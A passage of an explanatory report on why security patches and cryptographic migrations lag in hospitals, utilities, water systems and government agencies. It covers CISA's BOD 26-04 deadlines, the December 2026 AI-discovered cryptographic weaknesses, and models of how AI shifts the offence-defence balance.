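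Manufacturers' testing probably delays medical device patches more than FDA review does, although people often blame the FDA. The FDA has long said that it doesn't normally need to review a change made solely to improve security, but the manufacturer still has to show that the device works safely afterwards. Some software changes do require a new application, and *Health care's biggest cybersecurity vulnerability is structural*, an op-ed on Digitpatrox by the patient advocate and security researcher Andrea Downing, lists regulatory clearance among the things a hospital may have to wait for.

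### Patch deadlines for hospitals

US hospitals face no fixed federal deadline for patches. The Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US health privacy law, requires them to manage risks to patient data but lets them decide the timing. In January 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services' *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* proposed patching deadlines of 15 days for critical risks and 30 days for high risks.

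Many healthcare organisations considered the patching limits too aggressive, HIT Consultant reports, and commenters thought the rule's timetables did not account for limited resources, particularly those of smaller and rural providers. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*, HHS received nearly 5,000 comments, and more than 100 health systems and other providers joined a letter asking it to withdraw the proposal.

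The government had planned to finish its changes to the HIPAA Security Rule in May 2026. It now projects July 2027 and classes the work as a "long-term action" (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026, *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*). Even that date may be optimistic. HHS finalised a separate HIPAA rule on privacy in November 2026, five years and 11 months after proposing it (Alder, 2026, *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*). At the same pace, the patch deadlines would become final in December 2030.

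The proposal also uses terms whose meaning will change over time. The EHR Association, a trade group for makers of electronic health records, objects in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) that the rule would require encryption to meet "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. Naming specific standards would make compliance easier to judge, but they might become outdated before HHS could revise the rule.

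A final rule would do little about the delays in the DCMTK case. The 15 days would start when a hospital identifies the need for a patch or, if none exists yet, when one becomes available. A hospital waiting for its supplier's corrected imaging software would not yet face a deadline. The proposed limits would mainly affect ordinary computers and servers, for which software makers already supply patches, and could help a good deal there.

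### Small and rural hospitals

A large teaching hospital can press a manufacturer for an update or threaten to buy its next scanner elsewhere. Downing observes that community and rural hospitals have less bargaining power, older equipment and fewer technical staff. CSC 2.0's *Healthcare Cybersecurity Needs a Check Up* (2024) says rural hospitals lack the money to invest enough in security.

The American Hospital Association's *Protecting Care Delivery from Cyber Disruption* (2026) describes a team of six at Reeves Regional Health that manages hundreds of connections to outside suppliers. If there were 300 connections and each took two hours a year to review, the reviews would take 600 hours, or about a third of one person's working time. New monitoring software showed the team an active connection through the heating and air-conditioning system that nobody had known about, and they shut it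 down. The story also promotes the software, but the problem is common, and a hospital can't ask suppliers about equipment that isn't on its list.

### Why a control system can't restart at will

Utilities depend on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and substations. An office computer can restart overnight to install a fix with little harm. A protective relay in a substation detects faults on a power line and disconnects it within a fraction of a second. While the relay restarts, a backup relay has to take over, or the operator has to take the line out of service. Taking out a line requires agreement with whoever runs the wider grid, because power must flow by another route.

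Plants wait for planned shutdowns to install updates that would interrupt operations. A nuclear reactor typically stops for refuelling every 18 to 24 months, and some of its systems can be maintained only then. Refineries may go several years between major shutdowns. If a plant has redundant controllers, staff can install some updates sooner by patching one while the other runs, provided they trust the switchover.

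Utilities also need time to test updates. A substation may contain devices from several manufacturers that must exchange messages within milliseconds, and an update that delays one message could stop a relay from acting in time. Advisories such as CISA's *Siemens SICAM SIAPP SDK* (2026) include Siemens's standing advice for its grid products, which is to validate every security update before installing it and to have trained staff supervise the installation. For remote substations, this can mean sending a technician to each site.

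Nozomi accepts these constraints but argues that "rarely patch" made sense only while plants had no outside connections and attackers needed weeks to write an exploit. In the cost model for patch timing discussed earlier, a higher risk of attack does favor patching sooner, but a faulty patch costs far more in a refinery than on a laptop. If the risk of attack and the cost of a faulty patch rise together, the best patch date may hardly change, and the money is better spent on protecting the system until then.

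### Patch rules for power companies

Power companies have had binding patch rules for years. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. Version 6 of its standard CIP-007 requires a company to check at least once every 35 days for new security patches from the sources it tracks and decide which ones apply to its systems. Within 35 days of that evaluation, the company must either install each applicable patch or adopt a dated plan that includes a timetable for reducing the risk.

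If a supplier releases a patch just after one evaluation, the company may legally take 35 days to evaluate it and another 35 to install it, for a total of 70. If attackers start using the flaw on day 5, a compliant company could be exposed for 65 days. A mitigation plan can extend the wait much further, for example until the next planned shutdown, and a senior manager can approve an extension.

Allowing companies to write a plan instead of installing a patch is sensible, because a badly timed restart can cause harm. But it makes compliance figures a poor measure of how many systems lack patches. A company could comply for a year without installing any patches if it wrote a plan for each one and carried out the other measures in those plans on time.

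The 35-day period starts when the company's chosen source releases a patch, and for purchased equipment that source is normally the supplier. The 8 May corrections to libIEC61850 would not have started it for a utility whose relay maker had not yet shipped an update. The rule also covers only systems that NERC classes as having a high or medium impact on the grid. Many smaller power stations and substations are classed as low impact and have lighter requirements, with no 35-day patch cycle. The standards mostly exclude the local networks that deliver power to homes.

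### Water utilities

The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and roughly four in five serve 3,300 people or fewer. Some have a single operator, who may work part-time and look after the pumps, chemicals and computers. Power companies are typically much larger. A water system's failure usually stays local, but one power company's failure can affect its neighbours on the shared grid, which gave the power industry a reason to accept common standards.

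Federal rules for water are much weaker. A 2018 law requires systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and to certify every five years that they have done so. It sets no deadline for patches and doesn't apply to smaller systems, which are the majority. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Three states and two water industry associations challenged the instruction in court, and the EPA withdrew it that October.

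In May 2024, the EPA announced that more than 70% of the water systems it had inspected since the previous September violated basic requirements of the 2018 law. Some had left default passwords unchanged or let former employees keep their access. Many of the violations were for missing or incomplete assessments, which suggests that many utilities had not taken the steps that come before patching. The 70% figure doesn't show how many had unpatched equipment.

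In November 2024 the EPA's inspector general reported on external scans of 1,062 drinking water systems, each with at least 50,000 customers. The scans found critical or high-risk vulnerabilities at 97 of them, or 9%, which together served about 27 million people. The scans didn't cover smaller systems, which might do worse because they have no security staff, or better because they have little equipment on the internet.

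The lack of inventories may be the more basic weakness. An operator without a list of its networked devices can't tell whether CISA's warning about lib60870 affects any of them. In a 2021 survey of about 600 utilities by the Water Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body, only about three in ten had identified all the networked devices in their operational technology. The survey is old, and the true share may have been lower even then, because the utilities that answered were probably more interested in security than the rest.

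Many water systems have more urgent needs than patches. In late 2023 a group linked to Iran took over industrial controllers at several American water utilities. CISA attributed the break-ins to weak or default passwords on devices that were reachable from the internet. Operators could have prevented them in an afternoon, without a patch or a shutdown, by changing the passwords and disconnecting the controllers from the internet.

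### Protecting equipment that has no patch

Hospitals and utilities can use compensating controls while they wait for a fix. CISA gives much the same advice in most of its warnings about industrial and medical products. Its *o6 Automation GmbH Open62541* (2026), for example, recommends keeping control devices off the internet, putting them behind firewalls and separating them from office networks. Nozomi also recommends virtual patching, in which a firewall or sensor blocks traffic that would exploit a known flaw.

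| Control | What it can stop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate network | Direct attacks from the internet or from office computers | Intruders already inside, and forgotten connections |
| Switching off an unused service | Attacks on flaws in that service | Flaws in services that staff need |
| Virtual patching | Traffic that matches a known attack | Unknown flaws, new variants and some encrypted traffic |
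| Monitoring | Intrusions that staff notice and interrupt | Fast attacks, or attacks when nobody is on duty |
| Manual or paper procedures | Part of the disruption from a successful attack | The break-in itself and the theft of data |

These measures would have blocked many real attacks, including WannaCry. They also apply to most of the flaws Agarwal found. Agarwal advises operators who can't update libIEC61850 to restrict access to the MMS service and to switch off its file functions if they don't need them. This may remove the worst flaw without affecting normal operation.

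Other flaws are harder to contain. One of the four lets an attacker on the local network crash a program with a single malformed GOOSE message, so a firewall at the edge of the substation doesn't help against an intruder who already controls a device inside. The most serious DCMTK flaw can be exploited when a hospital's own program connects to a malicious or compromised image server, so blocking incoming connections isn't enough. Agarwal advises against using the affected storage mode with untrusted servers, but an attacker may have broken into a server the hospital already trusts.

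Separation also weakens over time, because hospitals have to send images to specialists elsewhere and let suppliers service their machines remotely, and each exception creates another route in. Trend Micro's *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare* describes how some imaging servers are on the open internet. The Astra models' success in AISI's Zero Energy test suggests that separate networks also provide less protection against capable AI agents than they once did.

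Virtual patching also requires someone to know what an attack looks like before a filter can block it. A hospital couldn't have ordered a filter for the DCMTK flaws between 12 May and 30 June unless its security supplier had noticed the fixes and understood them. The filter must avoid blocking legitimate traffic too, since a false alarm that stops a command to a pump can do as much harm as an attack.

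Imperfect controls become less adequate as attacks become easier to launch. Suppose a hospital faces ten serious attempts a year and its controls stop 90% of them, so one gets through on average. If AI raises the number of attempts to 100, the same controls let ten through, and the hospital would have to stop 99% to get back to one. A software update removes a flaw no matter how many people try to exploit it, so compensating controls are a poor permanent substitute for updates on devices that will stay in use for another decade.

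## How quickly can governments change their own systems?

Governments write security rules for hospitals and power companies, and also run old computer systems themselves. They use these systems to pay benefits, collect taxes and hold police records, so a botched replacement can stop a public service. Unlike most regulators of private companies, a central government can order its departments to patch faster. How well these orders work depends partly on the condition of the systems.

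### What auditors found

The UK's National Audit Office reviewed the government's cyber defences in January 2025. Departments were using at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024, and the government didn't know how vulnerable they were to attack. Departments had no fully funded plans to fix 120 of these systems. Independent assessors examined 58 critical systems and found that several basic controls were at a low level of maturity. One in three cyber security posts was vacant or filled by temporary staff.

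In 2022 the UK government promised to make the whole public sector resilient to known vulnerabilities and attack methods by 2030. Its *Government Cyber Action Plan* of January 2026 conceded that it would miss that target, so its adaptation lag is longer than the eight years it had allowed. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed. The forecast comes from an agency that wants more investment in security, but if it is right, the attacks will begin well before the public sector reaches the resilience promised in 2022.

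In July 2025, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) listed the 11 federal legacy systems that most needed modernising. Eight used outdated programming languages, four had hardware or software that the maker no longer supported, and seven had known vulnerabilities. Agencies had finished modernising only three of the ten systems on a similar 2019 list. The GAO picked the worst cases, so these figures don't describe a typical federal system. Age is also a poor measure of danger by itself. A 50-year-old payroll program on a well-isolated mainframe may be harder to attack than a two-year-old web server, although it becomes a serious problem once nobody can repair it.

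State and local bodies usually have less money and fewer specialists. The United States has about 90,000 local governments, and no auditor inspects them all to a common standard, so the evidence comes mostly from individual attacks. In Nevada, an employee downloaded a malicious copy of a system administration tool in May 2025. The state discovered the intrusion 102 days later, when ransomware disrupted more than 60 agencies, and took 28 days to restore services. Better monitoring might have kept the attacker out, though faster patching would not have.

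Patching mattered in the London borough of Hackney, where attackers encrypted data about at least 280,000 residents in 2020. The UK's data protection regulator found that the council had not patched all its devices and had left an insecure password on a dormant account. Some services took until 2022 to recover.

### Four tests for each flaw

On 10 June 2026 CISA ordered US federal civilian agencies to follow a new patching timetable, set out in Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 26-04. The directive replaced two earlier ones, according to ExecutiveGov. BOD 19-02, from 2019, gave agencies 15 days from detection to fix critical flaws on internet-facing systems and 30 days for high-severity ones. BOD 22-01, from 2021, created CISA's catalogue and typically allowed two weeks for each new entry.

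The new timetable depends on four yes-or-no questions, which CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* defines.

- Can untrusted people reach the machine over a public network?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue?
- Can attackers reliably automate every step from finding a target to exploiting it?
- Does the exploit give total control of the software, or reveal all the information on the system, rather than only part?

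The official table has 16 rows, one for each combination of answers. It can be condensed as follows.

| Machine and attack | Not in catalogue, partial control | Not in catalogue, total control | In catalogue, partial control | In catalogue, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not exposed, not automatable | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |
| Not exposed, automatable | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days + check |
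| Exposed, not automatable | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days + check |
| Exposed, automatable | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days + check |

"Next upgrade" means the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. "Check" means a forensic examination to find out whether an attacker has already broken in. The check matters because a patch doesn't remove an intruder who got in before it was applied. The three-day limit applies when any three of the four answers are yes, though news reports often say all four must be.

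### Two cases

If the directive had applied to the NHS in 2017, with its clock starting when Microsoft patched the WannaCry flaw on 14 March, staff would have had until 17 March to fix computers exposed to the internet. Those computers would have had three yeses, because they were exposed, the flaw gave attackers total control, and a program could exploit it without human help. Computers that outsiders couldn't reach would have had two yeses, which would have given staff 60 days, until 13 May. WannaCry struck on 12 May, so a hospital could have met both deadlines and still lost its internal computers.

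A listing in CISA's catalogue would have cut the deadline for those computers to three days. But CISA requires evidence of attacks before it lists a vulnerability, and Proofpoint published its account of the earlier cryptocurrency campaign after WannaCry had begun. The shorter deadline would have helped only if someone had noticed that campaign and reported it in time.

The second case is a hypothetical payroll server on an agency's internal network. It has a flaw that gives an attacker total control, but the exploit must be adapted by hand to each target, and nobody has seen it used. The agency may leave the flaw until the next upgrade, which could be years away. If an AI agent can adapt the exploit, the attack becomes automatable and the agency has 60 days to fix the flaw. If attackers then use it and CISA lists it, the agency has three days to fix it and must also check for intruders.

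The deferral is therefore safe only if the ratings are kept current. AI may automate many attacks that once needed a skilled person, and someone has to notice when this happens and update the rating. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, tells providers to assume that an exploit is automatable unless they have evidence against it. Under that assumption, the payroll server would have a 60-day limit from the start.

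An agency can also change its deadline by taking a system off the internet, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. If a flaw can be exploited automatically, gives an attacker total control and isn't in CISA's catalogue, disconnecting the system extends the limit from three days to 60. Once CISA lists the flaw, the agency has three days whether or not the system is online.

### Why CISA chose these limits

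CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) warns that attackers' use of AI "may further narrow" the time between a patch's release and the exploitation of the flaw it fixes. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that the agency linked the directive to Executive Order 14409, an order on AI that President Trump had signed the week before. CISA officials Chris Butera and Jonathan Spring argued that AI helps both researchers and adversaries find flaws, and that defenders were already struggling to keep up.

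The second argument has better support. The records of exploited flaws don't show that attackers have become steadily faster, but the number of flaws has certainly surged. Deferring unimportant fixes is a sensible response to that surge whether or not attackers speed up. At one large agency that CISA analysed, only 1% of vulnerabilities fell under the three-day limit, while 60% could wait for an upgrade.

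Tod Beardsley, who once ran the catalogue at CISA, nevertheless expects three-day deadlines to be frequent, and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Both could be right, because if 10,000 new flaws affected an agency's software in a year, 1% would mean 100 urgent jobs, or about two a week. The agency would be working to a three-day deadline for much of the year.

The forensic checks add to the work. According to Inside Privacy, CISA's recommended schedule starts when a flaw enters the catalogue. Staff should decide within two hours whether they need to investigate, so if CISA lists a flaw at 5pm on a Friday, they should decide by 7pm that evening. Within a day they should preserve evidence that would be lost if a machine were switched off, install the patch and begin containing any intruder. A full report is due within three days.

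Agencies also need answers to the four questions. According to the directive, CISA publishes answers to three of them for every CVE, leaving agencies to work out the fourth, exposure. But Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, puts the coverage at only 45.8% of CVEs. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells the missing ratings. In *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein adds that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that have no patch, or attacks that begin before CISA has listed the flaw.

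### Do agencies meet their deadlines?

CISA reported in 2023 that agencies fixed flaws in its catalogue nine days faster on average than other flaws, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems. The agencies' legal deadlines may not explain all of this difference. The organisations in Moody's data also fixed catalogue flaws sooner than other flaws, although most had no legal deadline, so telling people which flaws attackers use seems to help by itself.

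BOD 22-01 required agencies to report their progress but, SecurityWeek notes, did not penalise those that missed the deadlines. Compliance was poor with another binding directive, BOD 25-01, which told 102 agencies to adopt secure settings for their cloud services by 20 June 2025. Bureaucracy Times' *The Directive Was Binding. The Compliance Was Optional* (2026), a blog's account of an inspector general's report, reports that 86% missed the deadline and 76% still did not comply eight months later.

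Those percentages work out to about 88 agencies and then 78, so roughly ten caught up in eight months. At that pace, the rest would need another five years. The count doesn't show how many settings each agency still had to change, and some may have been nearly finished. Changing cloud settings also differs from installing a patch, but one might have expected it to go faster, since agencies don't have to rely on a manufacturer, work with ageing hardware or wait for a plant to shut down.

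It is too early to judge BOD 26-04 by results, because agencies had until 7 December 2026 to start meeting its limits. CISA was setting very short deadlines before then. In *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 27 October that CISA had ordered agencies to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, by 29 October. Nobody yet knew how many attacks had succeeded.

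Cloud companies have a stronger incentive to follow rules on vulnerabilities than the agencies do. FedRAMP had planned to make its new rules for handling vulnerabilities compulsory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. After CISA's directive, it moved the start date to 7 December 2026 and the end of the grace period to 7 March 2027. A provider that doesn't follow the rules by then loses its certification, and with it federal customers. CISA can't make a comparable threat against a government department, which has to keep paying benefits even if its servers are insecure.

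None of this binds state or local governments. AFCEA, an association for military and government technology staff, reports that CISA "strongly encouraged" these governments to adopt the same practices. A town with two technicians could benefit from the advice to defer minor fixes but is unlikely to meet the forensic schedule.

### Why cryptography is harder to replace than software

A patch repairs one product. Some weaknesses lie in the mathematics that thousands of products share, and no single patch can fix those.

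Most secure connections begin with public-key cryptography. It lets two computers that have never communicated before agree on a secret key, and it lets a computer check a digital signature, which proves who sent a message or a software update. The common methods are RSA, which relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of very large numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography, which relies on a different hard problem. A large enough quantum computer could solve both. No such machine exists, but NIST published the first standards for replacements in August 2024. These replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, run on ordinary computers.

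To switch, an organisation has to find every place where it uses the old methods, including web servers, identity cards, door locks, backup tapes and the chips that check updates. Both ends of a connection must support the new method before either can drop the old one. Some older hardware can't run the new algorithms, so the organisation has to replace it. The White House estimated in 2024 that the switch would cost federal agencies about $7.1 billion by 2035, not counting military and intelligence systems.

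### The findings of December 2026

By the summer, researchers had already used the AI model Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a candidate for post-quantum signatures, and to attack a cut-down version of AES, the standard method for encrypting stored files and messages. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes both results, neither of which affected systems in use.

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems, which handle classified, military and intelligence work, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The agency said it did so because leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged everyone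 to switch as soon as possible.

British officials confirmed part of the story the next day. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the NCSC, called the discovery new and valid and said it concerned algorithms "currently in use". He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels.

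On 5 December the two companies responsible, Anthropic and OpenAI, came forward in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

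CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) points out that neither the companies nor the government have said which standards are affected, or whether the discoveries break them or only reduce their margin of safety. After attending a briefing, Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, advised people to assume that the problem covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves. The Financial Times, however, reported that the research did not break RSA-2048, a version widely used in online finance. The two accounts can both be true if the discoveries weaken a method without making its usual key sizes breakable, or if Prince was being deliberately broad to avoid revealing anything.

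Many people also confused these discoveries with lattice research that Anthropic had published on 30 November. That research found theoretical weaknesses in two of the new post-quantum algorithms, including ML-KEM, which computers use to agree on keys. CyberScoop reports that the foundations may be weaker than experts expected, but not by enough to stop using the algorithms, and the NSA has not announced any plan to drop ML-KEM.

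### Official deadlines and the companies' own

Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but they now aim for the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. Governments have given themselves longer. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's final plan in October, and *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026) lists its main dates. *NSA Warns Future Quantum Computers Could Break Widely Used Public-Key Cryptography* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that the NSA's rules for new purchases start earlier.

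| Who | What has to happen | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases support post-quantum methods | 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems have moved | First half of 2027 |
| US federal agencies | New methods for agreeing on keys | 2030 |
| US federal agencies | New digital signatures | 2031 |
| UK organisations | Highest-priority systems have moved | 2031 |
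| UK organisations | All systems have moved | 2035 |
| Users of NIST's standards | RSA and elliptic curves no longer allowed | After 2035 |

Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, reports that NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030. Organisations may still use a deprecated method but have to accept the risk. In December the NSA called for speed but did not change these dates, and the NCSC responded by pointing British organisations to its existing timelines.

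Two young companies that mostly run modern software in data centres should be able to move faster than a tax authority. Their target is still a useful measure of what is technically possible, because the standards and much of the software are ready. For example, by October 2025 more than half of the human traffic reaching Cloudflare already used post-quantum key agreement, mainly because a few browser makers had switched it on by default, so users didn't have to do anything. The move to post-quantum digital signatures has been much slower because it requires new certificates and often new hardware.

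Even 2035 is ambitious by historical standards. In 1998 a purpose-built machine found a key for DES, then the US encryption standard, in 56 hours. NIST approved a replacement three years later but allowed Triple DES, which applies the old method three times, until the end of 2023. Digital signatures rely on short fingerprints of files, and SHA-1 is one method for making them. SHA-1 already had a successor when researchers found a serious weakness in it in 2005. Browsers began rejecting it in 2017, and NIST plans to retire it completely at the end of 2030.

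| Old method | Replacement standard | End of approved use | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 2001 | 2005 | 4 |
| Triple DES | 2001 | 2023 | 22 |
| SHA-1 | 2002 | 2030 (planned) | 28 |
| RSA and elliptic curves | 2024 | 2035 (planned) | 11 |

The last dates exaggerate how long most users took, because NIST keeps a method on its list until the slowest systems have moved. But attackers look for those systems. Researchers showed in 2004 that MD5, an older fingerprint method, was broken. In 2012, investigators discovered that the spying program Flame had forged a Microsoft signature because one Microsoft service still accepted MD5.

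### Records that have to stay secret

An attacker can copy encrypted data now and read it when a method fails, and the NSA believes that adversaries are already doing so. The cryptographer Michele Mosca reduced the problem to a simple inequality. Let $x$ be the number of years the data must stay secret, $y$ the years until the organisation has switched, and $z$ the years until somebody can break the old method. Some secrets will leak if

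$$x + y > z$$

Suppose an agency sends medical records that must stay private for 20 years, and it switches to a new encryption method at the end of 2030, four years from now. The last record sent under the old method needs protection until the end of 2050, so that method would have to stay secure for 24 more years. Switching by mid-2027 instead would protect the records sent in the three and a half years between those dates. It would not protect records that an attacker has already copied, whereas a software patch installed late still protects a machine from the next attack.

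AI makes $z$ harder to estimate. Until recently, planners mostly tried to estimate when a large quantum computer would appear, and they could follow engineers' progress in building bigger ones. A mathematical discovery can come without warning, and two laboratories have now made one independently. Other laboratories may do the same and would not have to disclose it.

The cryptographer Matthew Green argued in July that a powerful new way of testing cryptography could hardly have arrived at a better time, because the world was already choosing new cryptographic methods (quoted in Willison, 2026). Weaknesses that AI finds now can still influence that choice. Green made an exception for the case in which AI undermines all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on. The results on HAWK and ML-KEM fall far short of that, but they mean that agencies can't treat the new methods as permanent.

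NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) advises organisations to prepare for cryptography that develops faster than they are used to. Agility means listing where each algorithm is used and writing software so that staff can replace an algorithm without rebuilding the product. An organisation can also combine an old and a new method for agreeing on keys, so that an attacker has to break both. Ivezic reports that NIST's final plan confirms a way to certify such combinations. An agency that builds ML-KEM into its systems as rigidly as it once built in RSA would have to repeat years of work if someone broke ML-KEM.

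## Can AI speed up defence as much as attack?

A model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the people who maintain the software. Better AI would leave the balance roughly unchanged if both sides had the same work, but defenders also have to install the fix on every machine, because an attacker needs only one that lacks it. How much this disadvantage matters depends on which parts of the defenders' work AI can do.

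### When more searching helps the defender

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) concludes that if attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws, the extra effort favours attackers at first and defenders later.

Suppose a program contains $N$ flaws. The attacker finds $A$ of them and the defender finds $D$, each at random. An attacker's find is a zero-day only if the defender missed it, so the expected number of zero-days is

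$$S = A \times \frac{N - D}{N}$$

The table applies this to a program with ten flaws when both sides search equally hard.

| Flaws each side finds | Chance that the defender missed a given one | Attacker's expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

In a system with ten flaws, an AI tool that helps the attacker and the defender each find five instead of one nearly triples the attacker's stock of zero-days. Improving the tool until each side finds all ten reduces that stock to zero, because the defender no longer misses any.

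Under the model's assumptions, programmers add no new flaws and the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. In practice, programmers do add flaws, so a defender has to find them faster than they appear. The second assumption may be too pessimistic because, as Garfinkel and Dafoe point out, automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws. If both sides found the same five, the attacker would have no zero-days instead of 2.5.

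For a hospital, the most doubtful assumption is that a flaw disappears once the defender finds it. Let $q$ be the share of the defender's finds for which the target has installed a fix. If both sides find $x$ flaws, the attacker can use

$$S = x\left(1 - \frac{qx}{N}\right)$$

This reaches its maximum at $x = N/2q$. If the target installs every fix, the maximum comes when each side has found half the flaws. If the target installs half the fixes or fewer, more searching keeps helping the attacker until no flaws are left to find.

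Organisations in Verizon's data fully fixed 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue. If $q$ is 0.26 and there are ten flaws, the attacker has about one usable flaw when each side finds one, and 7.4 when each side finds all ten. The 26% is a rough proxy for $q$, since a flaw counts as unfixed even if an organisation patched all but one machine. The formula also underestimates the number of flaws the attacker can use, because a published fix shows attackers flaws they hadn't found themselves.

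### Which advances help which side

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, then considers how AI might change each one. It concludes that there is no single answer, because AI will help with some tasks and not others.

| What AI gets better at | Who gains most | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws that are hard to patch, such as those in hardware | Attackers | A fix may be slow to arrive or make the machine slower |
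| Writing large amounts of new software | Attackers | Defenders have more to protect |
| Replacing manual controls | Attackers | Staff can't take over when the system fails |
| Testing updates | Defenders | Installing a patch usually takes longer than writing it |
| Applying standard security settings | Defenders, especially small ones | The work is long rather than difficult |
| Investigating alerts | Defenders | Staff have too many to read |

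Defenders can also slow attacks, for example by requiring a person's approval before anyone deletes important files or by limiting how quickly data leaves the network. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models the race between detecting an intruder and getting past a defence, and finds that small changes in relative speed can offset very large changes in the number of attacks.

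Suppose, as a simplification, that an intruder must get past ten independent defences, with an even chance of being detected at each. About one attack in 1,000 succeeds ($2^{10} = 1{,}024$). If defenders become three times as fast, the intruder's chance of getting past each defence falls from one in two to one in four, and about one attack in a million succeeds. Attackers would then need about 1,000 times as many attempts for the same number of successes.

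That is encouraging for a bank with ten working defences and staff on duty all night, but it means little for a town council whose security alerts go unread over the weekend.

### Organisations that weren't worth attacking

The offence-defence literature assumes that defenders notice a growing risk and spend more to meet it. Murphy and Stone argue that trailing-edge organisations, such as some councils, do neither, so even if the balance eventually favours Google, it may never favour them.

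They say attacks have been rare because skilled attackers are scarce and because attackers fear arrest. AI can coach beginners, so more people can carry out attacks. AI agents also leave fewer of the clues that investigators use to identify attackers, such as reused malware and regular working hours.

An attack is profitable when its chance of success times the payoff exceeds its cost. The hacker who sent agents against 1,200 online shops spent about 1/23 of what a skilled person's time would have cost in the earlier example. To make such attacks as unprofitable as before, the shops would have to cut the attacker's success rate 23-fold, from about 8% to below 0.4%. Being slightly harder to attack than other shops doesn't help a shop much if the agents try them all.

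One objection is that attackers may hold back for a different reason, the fear that a damaging attack will provoke a government. If so, making attacks cheaper wouldn't lead to many more of them. Murphy and Stone reply that restraint becomes harder to coordinate as more people become able to attack, and that attackers can't predict the damage. They cite the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which led to fuel shortages in the southern United States that the alleged attackers said they hadn't intended.

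The gang behind the Colonial Pipeline attack announced about a week later that it was shutting down, and US authorities recovered roughly $2.3 million of the ransom, so retaliation has some force. But it mostly protects targets whose failure makes national news. No government is likely to retaliate over a dental clinic, so fear of retaliation can't explain why most clinics have escaped attack. Attackers' limited time is a better explanation.

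Murphy and Stone's argument fits hospitals less well than small utilities, because criminals already think hospitals are worth attacking. In 2023 the FBI received more ransomware complaints from health care than from any other critical sector. Even if break-ins become easier, extortionists will still have to negotiate and launder the payment. The argument is therefore strongest for organisations that attackers have ignored, and it implies a smaller proportional increase in attacks on those already under attack.

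AI could help defenders by writing fixes, reviewing new code, keeping an inventory of machines and spotting intruders. Fixes and code review can help even a badly run organisation, because its suppliers do the work and it only has to install the updates. An inventory or monitoring system has to fit each organisation's own network. An AI inventory might have found the server that Equifax forgot, but Equifax would still have had to buy the tool, connect it and act on the result.

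### Finding flaws and writing fixes

AI has improved most at finding flaws. On CyberGym, an academic test, language models found under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether AI systems could both find and fix software flaws in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched real open-source programs for flaws that the organisers had planted, and tried to patch them without human help. They found 54 and patched 43. DARPA has reported this as 77% found and 61% patched, which implies 70 planted flaws, and also as 86% and 68%, which implies 63. In the semi-final a year earlier, the systems found 37% and patched 25%.

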